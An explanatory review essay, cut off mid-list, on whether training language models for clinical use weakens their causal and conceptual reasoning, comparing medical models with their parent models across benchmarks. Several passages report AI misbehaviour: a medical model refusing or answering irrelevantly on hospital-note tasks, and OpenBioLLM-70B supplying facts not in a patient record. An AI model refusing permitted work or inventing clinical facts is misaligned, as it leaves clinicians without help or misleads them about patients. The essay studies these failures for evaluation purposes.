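# Does aligning language models for clinical use weaken their causal and conceptual reasoning?

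## What clinical alignment is, and why it might weaken general reasoning

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This training teaches it enough to answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation in almost any field, including medicine. Hospitals and companies use or test such models for clinical notes, messages to patients and decision support. Because a general model does not reliably answer as a clinician would want, developers usually adapt it first. Clinical alignment is the part of this adaptation that trains or steers the model so that its answers match clinicians' decisions, preferences, guidelines and safety standards.

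Clinical training may weaken a model's other abilities. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it uses for every task, so a change that improves its answers about chest pain can alter its answers about anything else. The particular concern is that a clinically trained model gets better at matching a patient to a familiar pattern but worse at working out causes or applying a concept to a case that looks new. The obvious check is to compare the clinical model with its parent, the model before clinical training.

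### How a general model becomes a clinical one

*A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods developers use, in roughly the order they use them. In continued pretraining, the parent model still learns to predict the next word, but from biomedical papers, guidelines or hospital notes. Meditron, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 further trained on biomedical literature and guidelines. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce given answers or worked reasoning, such as solutions to exam questions or doctors' replies to patients. In preference training, people or a scoring rule rate competing answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings and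 then scores new answers during training.

Other methods don't change the model's weights. A developer can write instructions and sample cases into the prompt, or use retrieval, in which software looks up guidelines or papers and adds the relevant passages to the question. Retrieval can replace much of a model's medical training. In *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, Google's medical model MedGemma had no significant advantage over the general model Gemma once both had the source material.

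### Clinical alignment and domain specialisation

Domain specialisation means further training on medical material to add knowledge or skill, whether or not it changes the model's aims. Developers often specialise and align the same model, so the two are easy to confuse, but either can succeed without the other. For example, a model can answer cardiology questions well and still give a frightened patient a confident diagnosis over chat.

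In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define healthcare alignment by professional standards and clinicians' preferences, and do not mention added knowledge. *ProMedical* (2026) similarly separates preference alignment from pretraining and fine-tuning on medical text, which improve competence. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), repeated preference training improved the balance of safety and helpfulness in Meditron as well as in the general-purpose Llama. This suggests that Meditron's medical pretraining had not already aligned it.

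The main benchmarks differ along the same line.

- MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, 61,097 of them by Sha and colleagues' count, and most studies of English-language models use the US part.
- MedXpertQA is a later and harder set of expert-level exam questions across many specialties, with a text part and a part that includes images.
- HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own list of physician-written criteria against which a grading model scores the reply.

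The two exam sets mostly measure what specialisation should improve, while HealthBench comes much closer to measuring alignment. None of the three scores causal reasoning separately.

Studies of one kind of change are regularly used as evidence about the other. *Aligning Large Language Models for Clinical Tasks* (Manathunga and Hettigoda, 2023) calls its method an alignment strategy. The method has GPT-3.5 expand an exam question, guess an answer from retrieved textbook passages and then choose among the options. Manathunga and Hettigoda evaluate it by its score of 70.63% on a subset of US licensing questions. They did not change the model's weights or measure preferences or safety, so the result is not evidence about what alignment does to a model.

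*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM, which Google made by tuning the general model Flan-PaLM on a handful of example answers. A panel of clinicians judged that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's long answers agreed with scientific consensus, against 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's, and rated 5.9% as potentially harmful, against 29.7%. These results measure alignment, and they come from 140 questions with one clinician rating each answer. The study's well-known score of 67.6% on MedQA belongs to Flan-PaLM, so it is not evidence that alignment left exam reasoning intact. The team had not yet thoroughly analysed how the tuning affected multiple-choice accuracy.

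Supervised fine-tuning can specialise a model or align it, depending on the training data. Exam questions specialise it, while replies that clinicians wrote or approved as examples of good practice align it.

### Causal and conceptual reasoning

Causal reasoning is working out what causes what, what an intervention would change, and what would have happened otherwise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges these questions on a three-level ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. They arise, for example, with a 62-year-old woman who started a statin for high cholesterol six weeks ago and now has aching thighs.

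At the level of association, the question is whether muscle pain is more common among patients like her who take a statin than among those who do not, which means comparing P(pain | statin) with P(pain | no statin). Patient records are enough to answer it, and so is knowing which words often appear together in medical text.

At the level of intervention, her doctor wants to know whether the pain would go away if she stopped the drug. This is written P(pain | do(no statin)), where "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing it. The result can differ from the association. An underactive thyroid raises cholesterol, which leads to statin prescriptions, and it also makes muscles ache. If she has an underactive thyroid and it is causing her pain, the pain will continue after she stops the statin, and a thyroid test is more useful than a change of drug. Sim and Chen (2025), in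 *Critique of impure reason*, give a similar case from paediatrics, in which children who take paracetamol wheeze more often, but viral infections might explain both.

The counterfactual question is whether this woman, who took the statin and has muscle pain, would have the pain now if she had never started the drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a randomised trial found muscle pain in 6 of 100 people on the statin and 5 of 100 on placebo. The statin then adds one percentage point of risk. If it never prevents pain in anyone, five of the six people with pain on the statin would have had it anyway, so the chance that the drug caused a given patient's pain is one in six. A model can recall the one-point difference correctly and still attribute this woman's pain to the statin.

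Conceptual reasoning is applying a known concept or mechanism correctly to a case that does not look like the familiar examples. Manathunga and Hettigoda reprint an exam question about a man who has had minor infections since childhood. Minutes into his first blood transfusion, he develops itching, breathlessness and a sharp fall in blood pressure. The answer is selective IgA deficiency. His blood lacks a class of antibody, IgA, and his immune system attacks the IgA in the donor's blood. A model can reach this answer by remembering that exam writers pair this deficiency with this reaction. To show that it understands the mechanism, it would have to work out that washing the donor cells should protect him, because washing removes the plasma and the IgA in it. It would show a stronger grasp if it recognised the same process in a child with severe haemophilia who reacts to infusions of the clotting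 factor that his body has never made.

There is little evidence on either ability. Sim and Chen found few studies of how medical models reach their conclusions, rather than how often they are right.

### Reasons to expect a loss

The oldest reason is that new training can overwrite earlier learning stored in the same weights, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits its discovery to McCloskey and Cohen and to Ratcliff, who worked with small networks around 1990. In one of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, a network learned the 17 simple sums that involve adding one, then began training on the sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15.

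That tiny network never saw the old sums again, so it marks a worst case. French also describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned it very quickly, so a lower score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Milder forgetting does occur in modern medical training, however. The developers of *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a Chinese medical model, found it difficult to raise medical ability in an already well-trained model without giving up general ability. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions cut the average on three general benchmarks from 86.1 to 81.3, but a modified method kept it at 84.5, so much of the loss depended on the training method.

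Such a loss is called an alignment tax, meaning ability that a model loses as a side effect of being trained to behave as people want. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported an early measurement in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their preference training made GPT-3 much more useful to the people rating it but lowered its scores on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation.

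Narrow training data might also weaken general reasoning. Training rewards whatever gets the training examples right, so if recognising a pattern is enough, the model doesn't have to learn to work through the mechanism. A small experiment by Lyu and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave GPT-5.1 the scoring criteria for 3,000 HealthBench questions, had it write 9,000 answers, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 questions it had not trained on. The experiment shows that the gains didn't generalise, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning weakened reasoning the model already had.

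If raters prefer a familiar layout, guideline wording and caution, preference training may also teach those things in place of sound inference. Written criteria also require caution. Under one principle that Lyu and colleagues drew up with physicians, a model should state its limits and avoid a definitive diagnosis, prognosis or dose in serious cases that need a physical examination. This is sensible advice for a chatbot, but it also lets a model score well without committing to a causal account of the case.

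Clinicians' votes look different in *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), where they chose between pairs of answers and rated each answer on several criteria. Across 5,168 comparisons, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R², a measure of fit, of 0.588 against 0.551). Refusing to answer or sending the patient to a doctor predicted almost nothing (0.0002). So the votes lend some support to the worry about format, although clarity and completeness are also part of the substance of a medical answer. They lend none to the worry about caution, but cautious answers were rare in the sample and had little chance to win votes. Clinicians rated the chosen answer no higher than the rejected one on clinical reasoning in 41.5% of comparisons, and lower in only 2.4%. This suggests that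 a reward built from such votes would often fail to favor good reasoning, though it would seldom penalize it.

### Reasons to expect none

Medical texts contain a lot of causal knowledge. Physiology and pharmacology textbooks explain mechanisms, trial reports describe interventions and their results, and good case discussions cover what would have happened under another treatment. Training on this material might make a model better at causal questions, including those outside medicine. Any benefit would depend on the text, since billing codes and terse ward notes contain much less causal knowledge than textbooks do.

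Early research on forgetting also gives some support here. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained networks on random samples from a highly structured domain, later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. The new examples resembled what the networks had already learned, so they did not disrupt it. Language is structured in this way, and a modern parent model has been trained on an enormous sample of it.

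Large models may also have enough capacity to be aligned without losing other abilities. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a long prompt full of helpful, polite conversations, with no change to the weights. The prompt reduced coding ability in small models and improved it in those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports much the same pattern for preference training. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before when given no worked examples and equally well when given a few.

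These results may not carry over to the models developers adapt now. Askell and colleagues trained their models on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about eight per parameter for the largest model. According to Sha and colleagues, Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for its 8-billion-parameter version. Longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to later changes in its weights, according to research reviewed in *HyperRepair* (2026). A small, heavily trained model may therefore tolerate further training less well than its size suggests, and small models are the cheapest for a hospital to train.

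Finally, developers can mix general data into clinical training to help preserve a model's earlier abilities. Ouyang and colleagues did this with updates on the original pretraining text and greatly reduced their alignment tax without lowering human ratings. Continued pretraining need not do damage either. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), models adapted to German clinical text showed no catastrophic forgetting on German tests of general knowledge, science, arithmetic and commonsense, and some improved slightly. None of those tests was designed to measure causal reasoning, so the results are evidence against a broad collapse but don't rule out a narrower loss.

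### What each view predicts

LessWrong's *alignment tax* page describes two extremes, one where a model loses nothing through alignment and one where it loses everything, and suggests that the truth is probably in between. For clinical models, the useful question is where a loss would appear. The table compares a derived model with the model it was built from.

| Test | If clinical training weakens reasoning | If it does not |
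|---|---|---|
| Causal questions outside medicine | The derivative scores lower | The scores are equal, or the derivative gains |
| Medical questions at each level of the causal ladder | Gains at association shrink or turn into losses at intervention and counterfactual | Any gains hold at all three levels |
| A known concept in an unfamiliar case | The derivative's score falls further than the parent's when the case looks new | It falls no further than the parent's |
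| More clinical training by the same method | The loss grows | No steady loss appears |

A better MedQA score is not evidence for either side, since both expect medical training to help with medical exams. In practice the gain is often small. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that medical models, used as released, were overall no better than the models they were adapted from. If a loss in general reasoning appears only in small models, that strengthens the argument from spare capacity. If the loss disappears when developers mix in general data, while the clinical gains remain, then the training recipe caused it, rather than clinical alignment itself.

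Fine-tuning can lower a model's score on a reasoning test without weakening its reasoning. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) notes that models often lose some of their ability to follow instructions when developers fine-tune them on a single medical task. A model that ignores the required answer format will fail the test even if it can reason through the questions. *HyperRepair* cites evidence that a steady overall score can hide losses on some questions behind gains on others, so a fair test has to compare the parent and derivative models question by question.

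## Comparing a clinical model with the general model it came from

To measure the effect of clinical training, a tester has to compare the clinical model with the general model it came from. The two have the same architecture and size and share most of their training, so clinical training is the main possible explanation for any difference between them. An unrelated general model may also be larger, newer or better prompted, and any of these can affect the results more than clinical training does.

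Let C be the clinical derivative's score, P its parent's score and G the score of some other general model. Then

C − G = (C − P) + (P − G)

and only C − P measures the clinical training. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which describes medical versions of the general model Gemma 3, has numbers that show the difference. On MedQA, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 64.4%, its parent scored 50.7%, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.6%. MedGemma was therefore 28.2 points behind Gemini but 13.7 points ahead of its parent. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that medical training had failed, when the parent had started 41.9 points behind.

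A tester can easily compare a clinical model with the wrong parent. Developers often release a general model as both a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word, and an instruct or chat version, which has also been trained to follow instructions. If a team builds its clinical model on the base version and a tester compares it with the instruct version, the missing instruction training will look like damage from the clinical training. A comparison can also overstate the benefit of the clinical material. When the parent is a base model and the clinical training included ordinary conversations, some of the gain comes from learning how to answer a question at all.

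### Ten medical models and their parents

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, by Jeong, Mani and colleagues, carefully compares ten medical language models with the general models they were built from, all versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral 7B. The medical models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the team tested each pair on 22 sets of questions with fixed answers. Eight sets use clinical notes, and the others, such as MedQA, test medical knowledge. The team also tested two medical models that take images as well as text, and these were mostly indistinguishable from the general models they were built from.

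Small details of a prompt can change a model's answers, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose a prompt for each model separately. They generated ten random layouts for the question and its options, added a standard one, and drew ten sets of three worked examples, which made 110 combinations. For each model, they used the combination that scored highest on questions kept apart from the test. If a medical model's developers had recommended a layout, Jeong and colleagues kept it and searched only over the examples.

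They then used the bootstrap to check whether each difference could be due to chance. For a test of, say, 1,000 questions, they drew 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and calculated how far the medical model was ahead of or behind its parent. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. They counted a win for the medical model if the whole range was above zero, a loss if it was all below zero, and a tie if it included zero. A two-point lead with a range from −1 to +5 would therefore count as a tie.

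The table gives the medical models' results as percentages of all the pairings of a model with a question set.

| Questions | Condition | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples in the prompt | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge | Both models fine-tuned on the task | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | No examples in the prompt | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
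| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes | Both models fine-tuned on the task | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The worst result, 56.7% losses on clinical notes, comes from only 30 pairings, with 8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses. Most of the notes were too long to fit in a prompt alongside three examples, so only three of the eight question sets remained. In two of them, the task is to say what an abbreviation in a note stands for. In the third, MedNLI, it is to decide whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, contradicts it or does neither. Both tasks are useful in a hospital, but neither requires explaining what caused a patient's illness or what a treatment would change.

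Some of the losses also came from how the models answered. In the main tests, a model could write anything, and the team looked for the correct option in its text. When the models could produce only an option's letter, losses on clinical notes fell from 56.7% to 43.3% with three examples in the prompt, and losses on knowledge questions fell from 38.2% to 14.6%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B was the most extreme case. Without examples, it lost to its parent on all eight sets of clinical notes, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant, but it won on half of them when it could answer only with a letter.

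Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models of each pair on the training questions for each task. They used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. After fine-tuning, the medical models never lost on knowledge questions, but their average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, nine in ten pairings were ties. So the medical models could learn whatever they lacked on these tasks with further training. The ability may still have been in their weights, as in the rapid relearning that French described in small networks, or the training may have taught it afresh, since MedNLI alone has more than 11,000 training questions.

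Almost all of these medical models trained mainly on papers from PubMed, the index of biomedical research, and general models' training data often includes PubMed already. Training on the same papers again may add little, which would explain the lack of gains.

Even these pairs differ in more than medical training. Clinical-Camel-70B learned partly from general chatbot conversations, and its parent was the base version of Llama 2. Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B outperformed its parent on seven of the eight sets of clinical notes. With three examples to show the parent what an answer should look like, it did so on none of the three sets that remained in the comparison. The team warned that the result without examples might overstate the medical model's advantage.

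### How a shared prompt can create a gain

Most evaluations give both models the same prompt, which can favor one of them. Jeong and colleagues tested this by finding the best prompt for each medical model and giving it to the parent model as well. On 11 sets of knowledge questions, Clinical-Camel had six wins, five ties and no losses against its parent with the shared prompt, but no wins, seven ties and four losses when each model had its own prompt.

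For one of these sets, the prompts that worked best for the two models had the same instruction and question wording. Apart from the worked examples, they differed mainly in punctuation. Clinical-Camel did best when the labels "Question" and "Answer" were enclosed in pairs of asterisks, and Llama 2 did best when they followed three hash marks. A developer who tuned the prompt for the new model and then reused it for the old one could in good faith report a medical improvement that came mostly from punctuation.

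Skipping the significance test makes the problem worse, because every small difference then counts as a win or a loss. With both shortcuts, the medical models' win rate on knowledge questions rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when the prompts contained no examples. Neither shortcut is unusual. Of the nine earlier evaluations the team reviewed, three did not compare the medical model with the general model it came from, and none tested for significance.

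The same mistake can make a clinical model appear to have lost ability. A hospital that has spent a year refining its prompts for a general model, and then uses them unchanged on a clinical derivative, may find that the derivative does worse at everything. The hospital should search for prompts that suit the derivative before it blames the training.

### Losses on tasks that need little medical knowledge

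In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) compared medical and general models on tests that the medical models were unlikely to have seen in training. They used 487 case challenges from two medical journals and hospital tasks such as summarising a patient's problems, assigning billing codes and answering questions about long records. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, most of the medical models did worse than the general ones, especially on tasks that do not focus on medical knowledge.

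The clearest example is OpenBioLLM-70B, because it was compared with its actual parent, the instruct version of Llama 3 70B. The two scored about the same on the journal cases, with OpenBioLLM at 66.4% and Llama 3 at 65.0% on one journal's cases, and 74.1% and 74.6% on the other's. They were also close on LongHealth, a test built on 20 fictional patient records, when the answer was in the record (80.2% against 81.7%). But when the record did not contain the answer and the model had to recognise this, OpenBioLLM scored 62.9% and Llama 3 scored 91.7%, so the medical model was much more likely than its parent to supply a fact that was not there.

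That is a serious fault in a clinical model, and a MedQA score would not reveal it. It is less clear whether it is a fault of reasoning. Training on exam questions, which always have an answer, might teach a model always to give one. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed its training data, so we cannot check whether this happened.

The smaller models show larger gaps, but those comparisons are weaker. OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0% on one journal's cases, against 64.3% for the instruct version of Llama 3 8B. But according to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B was built from the base version, and it mostly tied with that parent on knowledge questions. Dorfner and colleagues also found BioMistral-7B well behind version 0.2 of Mistral's instruct model, although its parent was version 0.1. It was the only medical model that beat its parent on knowledge questions both with and without examples.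 The two teams used different questions, so the choice of comparison model may not fully explain the different results, but it could easily turn a gain into a loss.

Some of the scores are also too low to measure medical ability. Meditron-7B got 4.9% of one journal's multiple-choice cases right, far less than guessing among a handful of options would give. The team had already rearranged the prompt because the model's first answers were incomprehensible. The team scored each summary by how many words it shared with a reference, which penalises a change of style as well as a mistake.

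Dorfner and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting might explain the losses. They note that models with only supervised fine-tuning seemed to lose less than models with continued pretraining, but say they don't have enough data to settle the question. OpenBioLLM-8B is a large exception in their own figures. They list it among the models with only fine-tuning, yet it trailed its general model by 34 points on the same cases where BioMistral, which had continued pretraining, trailed its own by nine.

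### Gemma and MedGemma

MedGemma is a more recent test. Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement says the developers took care to retain Gemma's non-medical capabilities. When Google continued pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model, medical images made up only a tenth of the data, and the rest was Gemma's original general data. The model then went through Gemma 3's usual final training with medical material added, which consisted of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, and reinforcement learning. The 27-billion-parameter text model had only this final training.

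Unlike most of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested, MedGemma clearly improved at medical tasks. Besides the smaller model's gain on MedQA, the larger model did better than its parent in AgentClinic, where it has to question a simulated patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis. On cases derived from hospital records, it got 46.0% right, compared with 35.2% for its parent. The *MedGemma Technical Report* also gives results on three general benchmarks, although few developers of medical models publish such results.

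| General benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 43.6 | 39.1 | 67.5 | 60.2 |
| Global MMLU Lite (questions in many languages) | 54.5 | 55.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 48.8 | 47.3 | 64.9 | Not reported |

Google calls the decreases minor, which is fair for two of the three tests. But on MMLU Pro, the larger model lost 7.3 points and the smaller one 4.5, each about a tenth of the score of the general model it came from. The test has 12,032 questions, so chance in which questions were included could account for only about 1.2 points in either direction.

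Google copied the general models' scores from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) instead of running those models again, so a change of prompt or settings may explain part of the drop. The same report leaves out comparisons between Gemma and other companies' models because of such differences in evaluation. MMLU Pro also tests both recall and reasoning across many subjects, and a single average does not show which of them declined. Still, the clinical model's general performance fell while its medical performance improved, even though Google designed the training to avoid a general loss.

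Results within medicine vary too. The smaller MedGemma fell from 77.8% to 70.8% on a set of college biology questions but improved on clinical ones. The biology set has only 144 questions, so the drop amounts to ten answers and could be due to chance.

*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds tests on clinical documents. On questions about discharge summaries, the first 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and its parent scored almost the same, 90.7% and 90.3%. On copying the results in laboratory reports into a structured file, the medical model scored lower than its parent on all four sets of reports, and on one set it scored 5 while its parent scored 52. Google then trained the new 4-billion-parameter version on such reports, and it scored higher than its own parent on all four sets, so training on the task could fix the weakness. But on SLAKE, a set of questions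 about medical images, the new version scored 59.8, down from 72.3 for the first version. The main text gives no results on general benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the drop on MMLU Pro persisted.

In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) ran both models in each pair themselves. They asked the same questions in several ways: requesting a direct answer, requesting step-by-step reasoning, taking a majority vote over five reasoned answers, and repeatedly prompting the model to keep thinking until it had written a minimum amount. The table shows each model's score for direct answers, then its best score from any method.

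| Questions | Method | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE (7,663 medical questions) | Direct | 44.1 | 47.2 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| MIRAGE | Best | 51.7 | 50.6 | 66.8 | 80.1 |
| PubMedQA, with the relevant abstract | Direct | 60.3 | 73.1 | 60.0 | 74.7 |
| PubMedQA, with the relevant abstract | Best | 76.0 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 77.4 |
| Israeli specialist exams (655 questions) | Direct | 35.7 | 37.3 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
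| Israeli specialist exams | Best | 52.5 | 43.2 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

At the larger size, medical training helped more when the model could reason at length. MedGemma led on MIRAGE by 4.6 points with direct answers and by 15.7 points with voting, though it trailed by 4.0 points with one of the shorter thinking prompts. At the smaller size, MedGemma led with direct answers, but not when both models used their best method. In that comparison, it trailed by about nine points on the Israeli exams.

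The Israeli exams are probably the fairest of the three tests. Their questions are recent and come from outside the English-speaking world, so neither model is likely to have seen many of them. In contrast, more than three-quarters of MIRAGE comes from question sets whose training portions Google used for MedGemma, and MedGemma may have trained on some of the PubMedQA questions themselves. On the Israeli exams, extra thinking raised the small general model's score by almost 17 points and the small clinical model's by only six.

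Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula propose that medical training narrowed MedGemma 4B towards confident, template-like clinical answers, so that longer reasoning reinforced its errors. This is very close to the general worry about clinical training, but their evidence for the mechanism is mixed. When given an abstract and made to reason for longer, the model abandoned 13.2% of its initially correct answers, the highest rate they observed. A model stuck in a template might change its answers less often. On PubMedQA, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut its score from 73.1% to 56.2%, and voting over five attempts brought it back to 74.3%. That looks more like unreliable reasoning than a fixed wrong belief. Whatever the mechanism, the larger MedGemma did not show the same weakness on the exams, which gives some support to the argument that bigger models have more capacity to spare.

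### Comparisons between unrelated models

Much of the public argument over specialised medical AI rests on comparisons between models built from different base models. In the best-known comparison, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) tested three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer clinicians' questions.

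The study had three parts: 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and a set of real clinical queries, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a post on a vendor's blog. There were 100 of these queries, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and they covered topics such as diagnosis, treatment and guidelines. Twelve physicians took part in a blinded, randomised assessment, and answers to the queries were judged on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The general models did better in all three parts, according to heise online's *Medicine*. The team had reached a similar conclusion with older models in a 2025 preprint, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues' *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which used 1,000 benchmark items.

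Both vendors objected. According to JMIR, a journal of digital health, OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and serious flaws in the method, and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study and apologise. Real-POCQi, a preprint, reached the opposite result. It used questions from OpenEvidence's own users, and OpenEvidence did best on all five qualities assessed. iatroX points out that the two studies used different questions, graders and model versions, and that the source of the questions may have favoured a different side in each.

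Such studies make the right comparison for a hospital choosing a product, since it will use the whole product and doesn't need to know which part makes it good. They can also show that a medical label doesn't guarantee better answers. But neither study measures C − P, because neither compares a clinical product with the model underneath it. The product may rely on a smaller or older model, search the literature before it answers, or follow rules that make it brief or cautious. Any of these could lower its score even if its developer never changed the model's weights. Whether OpenEvidence scores above or below GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't show whether medical training weakened the model.

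*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of a larger group of models, has the same limitation. Peng, Li and colleagues assembled 5,000 test items at five levels, from medical terminology to conversations with patients, and reported results for 18 general and medical models. Medical models led on some diagnostic tasks. In predicting a diagnosis, the medical models QoQ-Med and ClinicalGPT-r1 scored 0.605 and 0.575, and the best general model scored 0.272. General models led in conversations over several turns and in decision support, where OpenAI's o1 scored 0.744 and the best medical model scored 0.636. Compared as groups, general models were significantly ahead of medical models only at the two highest levels.

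Size alone could explain that. The medical models had 347 million to 14 billion parameters, while the general ones had 7 billion to a trillion. Models of equal size show no clear pattern. In diagnostic reasoning, the general model Mistral 7B scored 0.471, and three medical models of the same size scored 0.314, 0.602 and 0.640.

QoQ-Med's results look narrow in the way critics of clinical training fear. It was the best model in the table at predicting diagnoses but scored only 0.088 at recognising urgent cases, compared with 0.450 for Mistral 7B. However, the table doesn't include QoQ-Med's parent, so we can't tell whether training removed this ability or the parent never had it.

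Peng and colleagues call their third level "causal reasoning and comprehensive diagnosis", but one of the errors they describe there is on a question that doesn't require causal reasoning. In that error, o1 diagnosed cardiovascular disease in an active non-smoker with normal blood pressure and cholesterol. A model can get such a question right by knowing which risk factors go with which disease, so the question belongs at the level of association on the causal ladder. The general models' higher average at this level (0.581 against 0.453, a difference that was not statistically significant) is therefore weak evidence about reasoning on interventions or counterfactuals.

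### What a failure to gain means for general reasoning

A score on a medical test depends on what the model knows, how well it reasons with that knowledge and whether it answers in the required form. Clinical training can change each of these separately. If a clinical model ties with its general model on MedQA, the training may have changed nothing, or the general model may already have known the material. The clinical model may also have learned some new facts but become worse at using them, so that the two effects cancelled out in the average. The ties that Jeong and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that the training was poor value, but weak evidence about whether it improved or weakened reasoning.

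A clinical model doing worse than the general model it came from is more informative, provided that simpler explanations have been ruled out. Testers can give each model its own prompt, restrict answers to the permitted options, and see whether a little practice on the task closes the gap. Many of the losses in Jeong and colleagues' study shrank or vanished under these checks. The same checks have not been applied to OpenBioLLM-70B's tendency to answer questions when the record lacks the answer, or to MedGemma's drop on MMLU Pro. The MedGemma result could be checked fairly easily by rerunning Gemma 3 under the same conditions.

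A model can also improve on medical tests and get worse on general ones, as the larger MedGemma did. A developer therefore needs to run some non-medical tests on both the clinical model and the general one, at the size it intends to release, because the two sizes of MedGemma had such different results on the Israeli exams.

Questions that test for a loss of causal reasoning have to separate reasoning from recall. In the case of the woman with aching thighs, both models might recall that statins can cause muscle pain. If only the general model could work out when stopping the drug would not help her, the clinical training would have weakened the model's reasoning but not its recall.

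## Testing whether a model reasons about cause and effect in patients

The main way to test causal reasoning is to change one fact about a patient and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. Take the woman whose thighs ache six weeks after she started a statin. Two versions of her record differ only in her thyroid tests, which are normal in one and show an underactive thyroid in the other. A model that reasons about the cause of her pain should recommend treating the thyroid in the second version, and should be less confident that stopping the statin will help. If the model has only linked statins with muscle pain, it will give the same advice for both versions.

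The tester has to write down how the answer should change before running any model. Language models produce long, plausible answers, and someone who reads them first can easily find a reason to accept them. The tester also has to make the whole patient record consistent with the edit. If an old note still lists the thyroid as normal, a careful model might reasonably discount the new result.

This method is better at detecting failures than at confirming success. If the record is coherent and the answer stays the same when it should change, the model isn't using the changed fact. If the answer changes, the model may have worked out the consequences, or it may have learned a separate association for each version. Paired cases designed so that pattern-matching gives the wrong answer make it harder for the model to rely on such associations.

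### The Causal Sensitivity Score

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) applied the method to cancer care. The test uses 224 cases from tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Each case has a record, typically about 80,000 characters long, and a list of treatments chosen by consensus of a panel of oncologists. Turk wrote 12 rules for altering the records. Each rule specifies which cases it applies to, what text to replace, delete or insert, how the recommendations should change, and how to score the result.

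One rule concerns HER2, a protein that some breast and stomach tumours make in excess. Drugs such as trastuzumab and pertuzumab target it. Suppose a woman's record lists her breast cancer as HER2-positive, and the model recommends chemotherapy with both drugs. The rule replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative", and the model reads the altered record and writes new recommendations. A second language model, acting as judge, then compares the two sets of recommendations and gives a score:

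- 1 if the model has dropped every HER2-targeted drug
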